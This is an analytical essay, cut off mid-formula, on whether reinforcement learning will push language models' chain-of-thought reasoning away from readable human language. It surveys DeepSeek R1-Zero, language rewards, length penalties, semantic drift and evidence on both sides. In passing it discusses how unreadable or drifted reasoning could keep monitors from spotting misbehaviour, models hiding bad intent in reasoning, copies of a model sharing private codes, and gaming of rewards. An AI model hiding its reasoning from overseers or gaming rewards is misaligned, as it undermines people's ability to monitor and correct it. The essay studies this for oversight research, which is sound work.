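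In the same analysis, ARC Prize proposed that R1-Zero's training could create a "domain specific language" in tokens. Programmers use this term for a small language designed for one kind of task, such as the formulas in a spreadsheet. ARC Prize argued that ordinary language already works like this for reasoning, since people learn a word in one setting and apply it in another. It also argued that reinforcement learning could lead the model to develop its own vocabulary.

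R1-Zero could have had a private language, but the test gives no particular reason to believe it did. A private vocabulary ought to make some of the text puzzling to an outsider, and the testers found almost nothing puzzling. They could still have missed familiar words with altered meanings, which is how semantic drift would look at first. Showing this would require finding a word that R1-Zero consistently used in a new sense, and ARC Prize doesn't give an example. R1-Zero also used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with R1's 6,000, so if it had a private language, it wasn't especially compact.

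In *readability and language mixing issues*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user unakar also doubted the reports of strange text. Unakar had tested many samples, found the output "quite normal", and asked for evidence of the problem. Another reply reported mixing, but nobody posted a log when unakar asked for one. These few comments can't establish how common the problem was, but they are consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it happened "occasionally".

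### The claim that it wrote meaningless tokens

Some accounts describe more than language mixing. The introductory forum post *deepseek r1 for beginners*, for example, describes "half-English, half-code monologues" and "multi-language gibberish". DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero doesn't mention invented symbols or strings of meaningless tokens.

The closest first-hand source is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which tested 14 models. It reports that R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. This is direct evidence that some of the text would be unclear even to a reader who knows Chinese, although a later re-run of the R1 tests, discussed below, affects how strong that evidence is. Random words are also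 different from invented symbols with their own meanings, and the claim that R1-Zero invented such symbols seems to have no first-hand source.

Random tokens can get into reasoning without serving any purpose. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case in a smaller reasoning model. The model occasionally produced a token unrelated to the preceding text, and the token mostly had no effect on what followed. This tended to happen when no next token was clearly the most likely. Many very unlikely tokens then had a small chance each, and the random draw occasionally landed on one of them.

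The developers found that these tokens were still likely to reinforce themselves. If an attempt contains a stray token and ends in the right answer, GRPO makes the whole attempt more probable, including the stray token. Nobody has shown that this happened to R1-Zero, but its training also reinforced whole attempts in this way, and its penalty for departing from earlier text was too weak to counter the effect much.

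*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 also sometimes produced nonsense when its input or its own reasoning grew too long. This looks more like a breakdown than a new way of reasoning.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek wanted people to enjoy using its model, and readers preferred conversational reasoning in one language. So before reinforcement learning, its researchers gave R1 examples to imitate, a stage they call a cold start.

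The researchers made the examples from R1-Zero's own output, sampling several attempts at each of thousands of questions and keeping those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote more, using the human versions as a guide, and people checked the results. To deal with the mixing of languages, the researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

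The researchers could turn much of R1-Zero's successful reasoning into ordinary prose that was good enough to train another model. That would have been difficult if the reasoning had depended on a private code. However, they had first filtered out the least readable attempts, so their success is little evidence about those. They also remark that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors", but they give no example.

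R1's friendly, reflective manner therefore owes much to editing. Marjanović and colleagues warn against assuming that reinforcement learning rediscovered the model's human-like patterns. DeepSeek agrees, writing in the supplement that R1's vivid style mainly reflects its engineers' choices.

After the cold start, DeepSeek resumed reinforcement learning with an additional reward for language consistency:

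language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the question is in English and 30 of the 200 words in the reasoning are Chinese, the language-consistency reward is 170/200, or 0.85. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language gets the same total as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right one.

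The language reward can have a larger effect than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, but three are entirely in English and one scores 0.85 for language. The mean language reward is 0.9625 and the standard deviation is 0.065, so the mixed-language attempt gets a normalised score of −1.73. A wrong answer among three right ones gets the same score when only accuracy counts. On problems the model has mastered, a few foreign words are therefore penalised as heavily as a mistake would be on other problems.

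The reward measures only which language the words belong to. A string of random English words would get the full score of 1 on an English question, and so would fluent English in which some words had acquired meanings that people don't know. DeepSeek relied on its examples and filters to keep the text sensible in other ways.

It then used the improved model to generate about 600,000 examples of reasoning, discarding any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added 200,000 other examples, fine-tuned the original base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The scores, in percent, changed along the way:

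| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

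Training the model to imitate readable examples initially lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. R1 eventually recovered on AIME but never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. The table doesn't show how much of this remaining gap came from making the reasoning readable, because DeepSeek changed many other things between the two models, including training R1 for writing and general conversation.

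In an experiment described in the supplement, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on R1's reasoning, then trained it further both with and without the reward for using the target language. The share of words in that language gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same either way, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the reward.

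The reward reduced performance only slightly in that experiment, but the model had already learned from edited reasoning before the experiment began. We can't tell from this result how much the reward would have reduced performance if DeepSeek had applied it to R1-Zero from the start, or to a much stronger model.

### Whether mixing helps a model reason

A small loss in performance suggests that language mixing is sometimes useful. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking all English words while QwQ answered mathematics problems in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that an English word can be more precise than a Chinese one or take fewer tokens. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two.

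Yet on 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, blocking English made QwQ more accurate. Li and colleagues think QwQ had learned this kind of problem mainly from Chinese text, so its tendency to switch to English made it less accurate. Together, the two results suggest that a model benefits from being able to use the language in which it handles the material best. Mixing languages allows this, but it can also lead the model to switch out of that language. Blocking words may itself do some harm, because it forces the model into phrasing it would not otherwise produce.

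The researchers then compared QwQ's final answers with and without a change of language at thousands of points in its reasoning. In the larger of their training sets, 7,120 of 8,787 switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, 894 helped and 773 did harm. These figures suggest that most language mixing is closer to a habit than to a deliberate strategy, as Li and colleagues call it.

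The network seems to contain some information about which language switches will help. Li and colleagues trained a small second network to predict this from QwQ's internal numbers, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the general problems and 2.9 on the examination problems, though the gains varied considerably between trials. They also cite earlier interpretability research that found separate circuits for particular languages, and signs that some models work internally in a language other than English on certain tasks. A switch in the text may therefore sometimes reflect a tendency already in the network, but these findings don't fully explain the switching.

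Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's habit of mixing languages whether or not the habit is very useful. Li and colleagues found that the share of mixed-language answers from a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 25 to 100 percent during training. Early on, mixed answers scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have favoured them. By step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56, but they made up only 14 percent of answers, and by step 1,800 there were none. Training may have eliminated single-language answers after they had stopped being worse.

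### Which languages the reasoning drifts towards

The model knows both languages in these examples well. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the question is in a language the model knows less well. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on school arithmetic problems in several languages, rewarding correct answers.

During training in Ukrainian, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell from 98 to 0.3 percent, and nearly all the other words were English. Most of this change happened between steps 100 and 250. Accuracy on the Ukrainian problems rose by 17 points to 71 percent, and much of that gain came while the model was switching languages. During training in Korean, the share of Korean words fell by 8 points, and during training in Chinese, the share of Chinese words fell by only 1.4 points.

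A language reward like DeepSeek's kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but the researchers estimated that it lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 points. DeepSeek found a much smaller drop, presumably because its model already reasoned well in both of its languages. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may therefore reduce its accuracy much more when the readers need Ukrainian than when they need English.

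The drift isn't inevitable, since another small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, still wrote 99 percent of its words in Ukrainian after the same training. But when Park and colleagues trained that model in Korean for longer and on harder problems, the Korean share on the arithmetic test fell to 14.5 percent. Further training did little to restore a lost language.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a similar pattern in 14,000 chains of thought from 17 models and 23 languages. When models mixed languages, English or Chinese usually dominated. Questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often produced reasoning that was mostly Chinese, although none of these languages is related to Chinese. Models commonly switched languages to translate part of the question into one they handled better, or to quote it in its original language.

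Lin and Jurgens also had another language model judge whether each mixed text used words with appropriate meanings and whether it read naturally. Appropriate meanings correlated with correct answers, while natural phrasing showed no clear correlation. Unpredictable switching between languages correlated with wrong answers. These correlations don't establish causes, and a language model is an imperfect judge. But if models gained much by giving words private meanings, we would expect appropriate meanings to correlate with wrong answers, because a judge relying on ordinary meanings would mark the models' best reasoning as misusing words.

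In all of these studies the reasoning moved towards widely read languages that were common in pretraining, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly selects among habits the model already has. But most of the models were small and their training was short. The same pressure that moved Llama from Ukrainian to English would favour a code that no human uses, if a model happened to use one that produced more correct answers.

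R1-Zero is good evidence that reasoning can become less readable when nothing in training rewards readability. The best-documented change is that the model mixes two human languages. A reader who knows both can follow the result, and it is perhaps no stranger than the shorthand people use in their own notes. The reports of random words are harder to explain this way, but they would be evidence of reasoning beyond human language only if the words contributed to the model's reasoning.

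## The case that reasoning will leave human language

In September 2024, four months before DeepSeek published R1-Zero, Andrej Karpathy wrote that you can tell reinforcement learning is working properly when models stop using English in their chains of thought. Karpathy, a former researcher at Tesla and OpenAI, returned to the idea in January 2025 in a post about AlphaGo's move 37. He argued that such moves come only from large-scale trial and error, not from imitating experts, and that language models might find equivalents in how they think. He considered it plausible, and even likely if the training was done well, that they would invent a language that works better for solving problems but that people can't read.

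Four separate arguments suggest that AI reasoning will move away from human language. Some imply that the new language will be better than English for reasoning, while others imply only that the text will be harder for people to read.

### Most text that could work is not English

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different chains of thought that are 1,000 tokens long. If a writer of English has 100 sensible choices for each token, which is a generous estimate, then 10²⁰⁰⁰ of those chains are English, or one in every 10³⁰⁰⁰.

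Most token sequences other than human language are useless to a model that has just finished pretraining. But a token's effect on the model depends on the weights, and further training changes the weights. Suppose a model learned to write § whenever a triangle has a right angle, and to apply Pythagoras's theorem whenever it had written §. The symbol would then work as well as the words "right angle". An enormous number of such codes could lead to correct answers, so English is very unlikely to be the best one, and a reward for correct answers doesn't favour a code because people use it.

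A simple calculation shows how training might lead a model to a better style of reasoning than English. Suppose the model gets the right answer 90 percent of the time when it reasons in English and 95 percent of the time when it reasons in a strange style, which it at first uses once in a million attempts. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the probability of each style by its success rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of the strange style then grow by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, per round. After 256 rounds, the model uses the two styles about equally often, and soon afterwards it hardly uses English at all. If both styles succeed 90 percent of the time, the odds never change.

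The argument therefore holds only if strange text has some advantage, though a small one is enough. The model must also produce strange text occasionally, so that training can reinforce it. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English quickly because it could already write English. A model wouldn't write a complete private language by chance, but it could acquire the language one symbol at a time if each symbol helped a little.

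Korbak and colleagues make the point more cautiously than Karpathy. They observe that under older training methods, people wrote or judged nearly all the data that shaped a language model. Outcome-based training removes this influence and "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers greatly increase its use. They present this as a risk to watch for and don't say how likely it is.

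Karpathy later became more doubtful about reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports his view that reward functions are unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called reinforcement learning terrible, though better than what came before. His doubts weaken the prediction for current methods, because a crude method may never find the better language even if one exists, but they don't affect the claim that a better method would find it.

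It would count against the argument if a model kept reasoning in ordinary English through far more training than R1-Zero received, with no reward for readability and no edited examples to imitate. Defenders could still reply that the training was not strong enough, so to make the argument testable they have to specify how much training should be enough. A more direct test would compare strange and ordinary passages from the same model on the same problems. If the strange passages led to correct answers no more often than the ordinary ones, there would be no reason for training to favour them.

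### Saying the same thing in fewer tokens

Developers have a reason to want short chains of thought. As Andresen points out, every token costs computing power and keeps the user waiting. Some developers therefore subtract a penalty for length from the reward:

R = c − λL

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the question is how much 18 pens cost if a pack of 3 costs £2. The model has four ways to answer, with the following invented success rates:

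| Chain of thought | Tokens | Correct answers | Average reward, λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 18 pens in packs of 3, so that is 6 packs. Each pack costs £2, so the total is £12. | 30 | 98% | 0.92 | 0.68 | −0.52 |
| 18/3=6, 6×2=12 | 11 | 97% | **0.95** | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| § 12 | 2 | 90% | 0.90 | **0.88** | 0.80 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.82** |

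In this example, § is a private symbol that the model has come to use for "divide into packs and multiply by the price". A small penalty favours ordinary mathematical shorthand, which anyone can read. A larger one favours the private symbol, even though it leads to more mistakes. The largest favours writing nothing, so all the reasoning takes place inside the network. If the private symbol were as reliable as the shorthand, it would be the best choice under all three penalties.

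Once a model reliably solves a type of problem, even a small penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward between correct attempts. It did this with DeepSeek's reward for language consistency.

English can be compressed a lot because much of any sentence is predictable from the rest. Andresen argues that this redundancy wastes tokens, and compares its removal to the way speakers shorten "going to" to "gonna". Old English marked the subject and object of a sentence with word endings, which speakers gradually stopped pronouncing. Word order then became fixed, because listeners still had to know whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Andresen thinks nothing would force a chain of thought to make up for similar losses, since no person needs to follow it. This goes a little too far, because the model still has to use what it wrote. A model that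 lost track of who bit whom would get some answers wrong, and training would discourage that. But the model might keep track in a way that people couldn't recognise.

Korbak and colleagues mention that length penalties may also lead a model to skip important steps. The remaining text could then be good English and still be hard to follow, like a proof with "clearly" in place of the difficult step.

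If compression is causing the change, strange text should use fewer tokens than the plain English it replaces. Shortening a word's spelling may not save tokens, because many common words are already single tokens and an abbreviation may take two. Each token should also become harder to predict from the ones before it, since a predictable token carries little information. Strange text that is highly repetitive, or no shorter than plain English, would be evidence against the argument. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes repeats an odd word several times in a row, which is hard to explain as a way to save tokens.

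### Words that no listener has to understand

The third argument is that a model's language could drift even if strange text is no better than ordinary text. Andresen traces "silly" back to the Old English *gesælig*, which meant something like "blessed". It came to mean innocent, then pitiable and finally foolish. Each change had to be small enough for parents and children to understand each other, and the whole process took about a thousand years. Only the model has to understand its chain of thought, and training can change the model quickly.

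Semantic drift could begin with a model that writes "check" before it tests an answer against the question. In training, some successful attempts happen to contain "check" just before a change of method, and the model begins to write it there too. The network's later computation adapts, so that "check" now prompts the model to try another method. The model writes and responds to the word consistently, so its answers are as good as before. But someone reading the text would think the model had verified its answer when it had switched methods.

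Each sentence in this example would still look normal. *Linguistic Imperialism in AI* uses a similar point to argue against banning models that reason without words. It says a model could go on writing English while the words meant something else. A legibility score would not detect this change in meaning.

Chance alone would change a model's language slowly. Suppose each training step randomly adds or subtracts 0.01 from the logarithm of the odds that the model uses a word in a certain context. The typical change after n steps is 0.01√n. After 10,000 steps, roughly the length of R1-Zero's training, this is 1, so the odds have risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. If every step had pushed in the same direction, the change would have reached that size after 100 steps. But chance acts on thousands of words at once, and a new use may become entrenched when the rest of the network adapts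 to it.

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote a study of o3's reasoning by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outcome-based training produces significant semantic drift by default, meaning that words move away from their usual meanings. On this view, the result would be like a person's hurried notes, which are in English but might mean nothing to anyone else, rather than a wholly new language. Languages diverge in a similar way when communities are isolated from each other. Schoen also expects length penalties to cause some compression, but thinks drift is the harder problem for readers. Drift could keep a monitor from recognising evidence of misbehaviour even if the model never tried to hide anything.

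Schoen's main evidence is that o3 gave old words new meanings during training. He also cites R1-Zero, whose reasoning DeepSeek had to take separate steps to make more readable. Many other reasoning models write clear English, but Schoen doesn't count this as evidence against drift, because their developers may have trained the chain of thought directly or started from an earlier model's readable reasoning. Companies seldom publish enough detail to rule out either possibility.

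That reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because strange text counts as support and any clear text can be explained by undisclosed training. The most informative evidence would be a training run with no pressure on the wording, whose developer published every reward and every example. Researchers could save copies of the model during training, then give an early copy some half-finished reasoning from a late one, along with a plain-English version that the late copy wrote. If the early copy did equally well with both, the words would have kept their meanings, and this would be strong evidence against drift as the default.

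Even where drift occurs, readers may be able to follow some of the reasoning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives an example in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). Most people who hear "she scrummed him with the frying pan" guess that she hit him, although they have never heard the verb. Hinton says this is because the surrounding words allow only certain meanings, and he thinks language models understand words in the same way. If he is right, a reader could work out a few altered words from their context, but this would be much harder if most of the surrounding words had changed too.

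### Ideas that people do not have

A model might also stop using ordinary language because it has something new to express. Andresen remarks that a person can't explain quantum physics well with an eight-year-old's vocabulary. An AI system that understood a subject much better than people do might have the same difficulty with human vocabulary.

David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, developed this idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions and, according to The Decoder, to stop depending on human language or judgments. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought. A system that learned how to think from experience might discover more efficient ways to think, some of which would not use words.

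Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation preserves the errors of the people imitated. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both by making predictions, observing what happened and revising their ideas. A system that only imitates today's experts would be limited to their concepts.

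Sutton holds this view strongly, but he isn't predicting what today's language models will do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he objected that they learn what a person did in a given situation and can't predict what will happen. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company building agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The argument applies to language models only to the extent that they also learn from their own experience. Outcome-based training is a step towards this, but a reward for matching a known answer is a very limited kind of experience.

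People can often understand new concepts. Scientists regularly introduce them, name them and teach them to students. The argument supports the prediction only if AI systems learn concepts that can't be taught this way, perhaps because they have no short definition. For example, AlphaGo Zero's evaluation of a position depends on up to 361 points on the board and on millions of weights. People could name the positions that it rates as good for White, but knowing the name wouldn't help them recognize those positions.

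The argument would be weaker if systems that learned from experience mostly arrived at concepts that people already had, or at new ones that an expert could explain in a few sentences. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered most of the ideas in Go textbooks, and professionals adopted some of its new ones. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy writes that language models learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they work things out, as any good mathematics teacher would recommend. But these are early results, and they come from subjects that people know well, where the argument is weakest.

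### Private languages and alien minds

Hinton also told One Decision that people can currently see what models are thinking because the chain of thought is in English, but warned, "I wouldn't be surprised if they developed their own language for thinking". He gave no argument for this and said in the same interview that nobody knows what is going to happen. The remark shows that a leading researcher takes the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely that is.

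He also worried that AI systems might develop languages for talking to each other. Copies of the same model share whatever private meanings the model has acquired, so they could understand each other perfectly while a human reader could not. Their need to understand each other therefore wouldn't necessarily keep their language from drifting. Different models would have to agree on their meanings, but training them together could teach them a common code as easily as it could keep them using English.

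Pachocki makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on what happens to the text. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", made by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. He argues that because this process is so different from the one that produced human intelligence, we can't assume an AI system will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He adds that results get harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He would be wrong about that if researchers could explain a growing share of what each new model does, but he reports no such trend.

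OpenAI's policy on reasoning creates the conditions that the first and third arguments require. According to Pachocki, the company has tried not to supervise the chain of thought, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But a developer that never rewards or penalises the wording does nothing to keep it readable. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, takes Anthropic's account of its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a sign that reasoning may already be leaving human language. Pachocki says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning, but he does not list their having stopped writing in human language as a reason.

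## The case that reasoning will stay readable

As far as outsiders can see, most reasoning models still write something close to ordinary English or Chinese, even after a great deal of reinforcement learning, which counts against Karpathy's prediction. One explanation is that the models' odd habits come from odd text that people wrote, and that training seldom takes a model far beyond such text. The most detailed defence of this view is *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn.

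### The shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning

1a3orn gave logic puzzles to DeepSeek V3.2, a later reasoning model from the company that made R1. In each puzzle, the model had to work out the order of events named after animals. Anyone can generate new puzzles of this kind, so the model is very unlikely to have seen a particular one.

The model's reasoning begins in more or less complete sentences but becomes clipped further along the same chain of thought. It more often omits verbs, such as forms of "to be", and the spaces after punctuation marks, as in "1,2,3,4".

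This could be the start of the compression that Andresen predicts. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, the company restricted the length of its reasoning even though the model did better without the restriction. But the shorthand often fails to save any tokens. In one puzzle the model made a list of abbreviations for the animals, and 1a3orn checked how many tokens each one takes:

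| Word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these abbreviations saves a token, and two of them use one more than the full word. A later passage took 92 tokens with the model's abbreviations and 89 with full words. A code that evolved to save tokens would not shorten "Dog" to "Dg", but a person taking notes might, because it saves a letter. 1a3orn concludes that the model is imitating the notes people make partway through a long problem.

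The stray Chinese in models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. Usually it is a word that fits the sentence, such as 至少 ("at least"). Occasionally the characters make no sense but sound like characters that do. In one example, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and then choosing a character, so they can easily choose the wrong one. The model most likely learned the mistake from text that people typed in a hurry. There would be no reason for a new, efficient code to include such typing errors.

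These are good clues to the shorthand's origin, but weaker evidence about how it will develop. Dropping verbs presumably saves tokens, so the length penalty may be favouring the tersest human style the model knows. A phrase borrowed from someone's notes could also change its meaning later. The token counts come from one model working on one narrow kind of puzzle, though 1a3orn reports the same impression after reading hundreds of chains of thought from other models.

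If the human-notes explanation is right, the small drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward is not evidence that the model had begun to invent a language. The reward would also penalise a model that copied, word for word, the notes of a bilingual mathematician who switches between Chinese and English, and discouraging those notes might lower the model's scores a little.

Critics reply that text can be unreadable without being a new language. Hurried notes, for example, are unreadable when they leave out what the writer already knew. This is a fair objection to the essay's optimism, but not to its account of V3.2, where the model listed its abbreviations before using them and a reader could look them up.

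### New notation and denser English

1a3orn also questions whether anyone has ever solved a hard problem by inventing a language. Calculus came with new notation, but mathematicians use its symbols inside sentences of ordinary language. Lojban, an artificial language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not played a part in any important scientific discovery. If a new language greatly helped people think, someone would probably have noticed by now.

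The comparison with people is imperfect. Inventing a language is hard work for people and takes time away from the problem they are solving. Training adjusts how a model uses every token while it learns to solve problems, so a new use takes no separate effort. People have also invented programming languages and formal logic, which are further from English than calculus notation is.

But a new symbol is useful only if the model that writes it also responds to it correctly, and at first the model has no reason to. Consider again the model that might write § for a right angle, and suppose its attempts in English succeed 90 percent of the time. Attempts that use § succeed 95 percent of the time if the model responds to it correctly and 80 percent if it doesn't. Training will then discourage § until the model responds correctly more than two-thirds of the time, because 80 + 15 × ⅔ = 90. A model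 that drops "the" or switches to Chinese doesn't have this problem, since it already understands the result. This may be why the best-documented departures from plain English are shorthand and language mixing. Gradual drift in the meaning of existing words could also avoid the problem, because each change would be small.

Finally, the essay argues that a model under pressure to be brief could make its reasoning much denser and still write it in English. Good essayists, such as George Orwell and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, put far more into a sentence than present models do in their reasoning, and people can still read them. But this shows only that dense, readable text exists. A length penalty wouldn't favour it over unreadable text of the same length that worked equally well.

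### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Models may also stay close to human language because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what they already produce. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network that looked at handwritten digits. The network could name any even digit to signal that the one it saw was even. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it starts by giving "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits a combined 0.3. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it eliminates the odd digits and tends to leave the other two in their original ratio, at about 0.86 and 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that happen to say "8" would push the network towards always answering "8", which is just as correct but much further from where the network began.

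Shenfeld and colleagues found the same tendency in a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, science and the use of software tools, without any penalty for moving away from the original model. They attributed the tendency to the model learning from its own attempts. But the principle applies only to equally good solutions, and a model can still move a long way towards a better one.

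*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, measured token by token how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base version. The team had reinforcement-trained versions of a 32-billion-weight model solve AIME problems. At each token of the solutions, they compared the probabilities that the trained version and the base model gave to the possible next tokens. With one training recipe, the probabilities were almost identical at more than 98 percent of positions. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, they were almost identical at more than 83 percent. Where they differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

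When the researchers let the base model write but substituted the DAPO model's choices at about 8 percent of tokens, accuracy rose from 8 to over 44 percent, roughly the DAPO model's own score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model. Reinforcement learning had raised that model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Using the trained model's choices at 4 percent of tokens gave the base model nine-tenths of that gain, and forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" gave it about a third.

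A private vocabulary would probably show up in such comparisons as tokens to which the base model assigned very low probability, and these were rare. The method could miss some strangeness because it gives the base model everything the trained model has written so far, and once a passage has turned odd, the base model may continue it in the same style. The method also compares which words the models choose, not what they use them to mean.

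Other researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning produces new reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that base models could already produce the lines of reasoning found in their reinforcement-trained versions. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points. In a random sample of ten apparently new steps that a person had confirmed, nine also appeared in the starting model's attempts. But all 20 models started from ones that already wrote long chains of thought, so the comparison misses any earlier changes.

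These changes may be so modest partly because a reward contains little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 numbers, which controlled small adjustments to its 7.6 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 percent. The researchers point out that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas an example answer makes the model learn many details, most of them irrelevant. They also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make it unusually easy to improve.

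This limit doesn't rule out a new language. By the same measure, the accuracy reward could have supplied about 5.3 million bits over R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. Giving each of 10,000 words the meaning of another token in a 100,000-token vocabulary takes about 17 bits per word, or 170,000 bits in all. Reinforcement learning could in principle convey that much if the new meanings improved the model's answers.

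### Tasks that are new to the model

Most of these studies used problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why standard methods stay within the base model's abilities, and proposes adding outside structure so that the model can begin to succeed on such problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training matters too. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model helped it solve more problems, even when it was allowed 32 attempts at each. After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. Models may therefore have stayed close to their starting points partly because of how developers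 chose to train them.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that language drifts precisely when a task is new to the model. They trained three small base models on school arithmetic problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on written solutions. Other small models then read the beginning of each chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. A negative score in the last column means that they followed the reinforcement-trained model less well than the fine-tuned one:

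| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion weights | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as readable as the fine-tuned version's. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became relatively harder to follow. Even copies of Llama trained with the same reinforcement learning but different random choices were worse at following each other's reasoning than the fine-tuned copies were. This suggests that each copy had changed in its own way.

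The result fits the evidence on both sides, but it is less alarming than it looks. The models used for comparison had been fine-tuned to imitate clear written solutions, which may have made their text clearer and so explain part of the gap. A chain of thought that relies on details in the question would also score badly, because the readers couldn't see the question. And when a model gets three-quarters of its answers wrong, its reasoning may simply be muddled. In one example, Llama confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller partly address this by comparing models of similar accuracy, and they acknowledge that the text never became as unreadable as some reasoning from the largest models.

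They also offer a proof that developers cannot limit language drift without limiting a model's reward. They define drift as the average, over many questions x, of

Σ P(z, y | x) log [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

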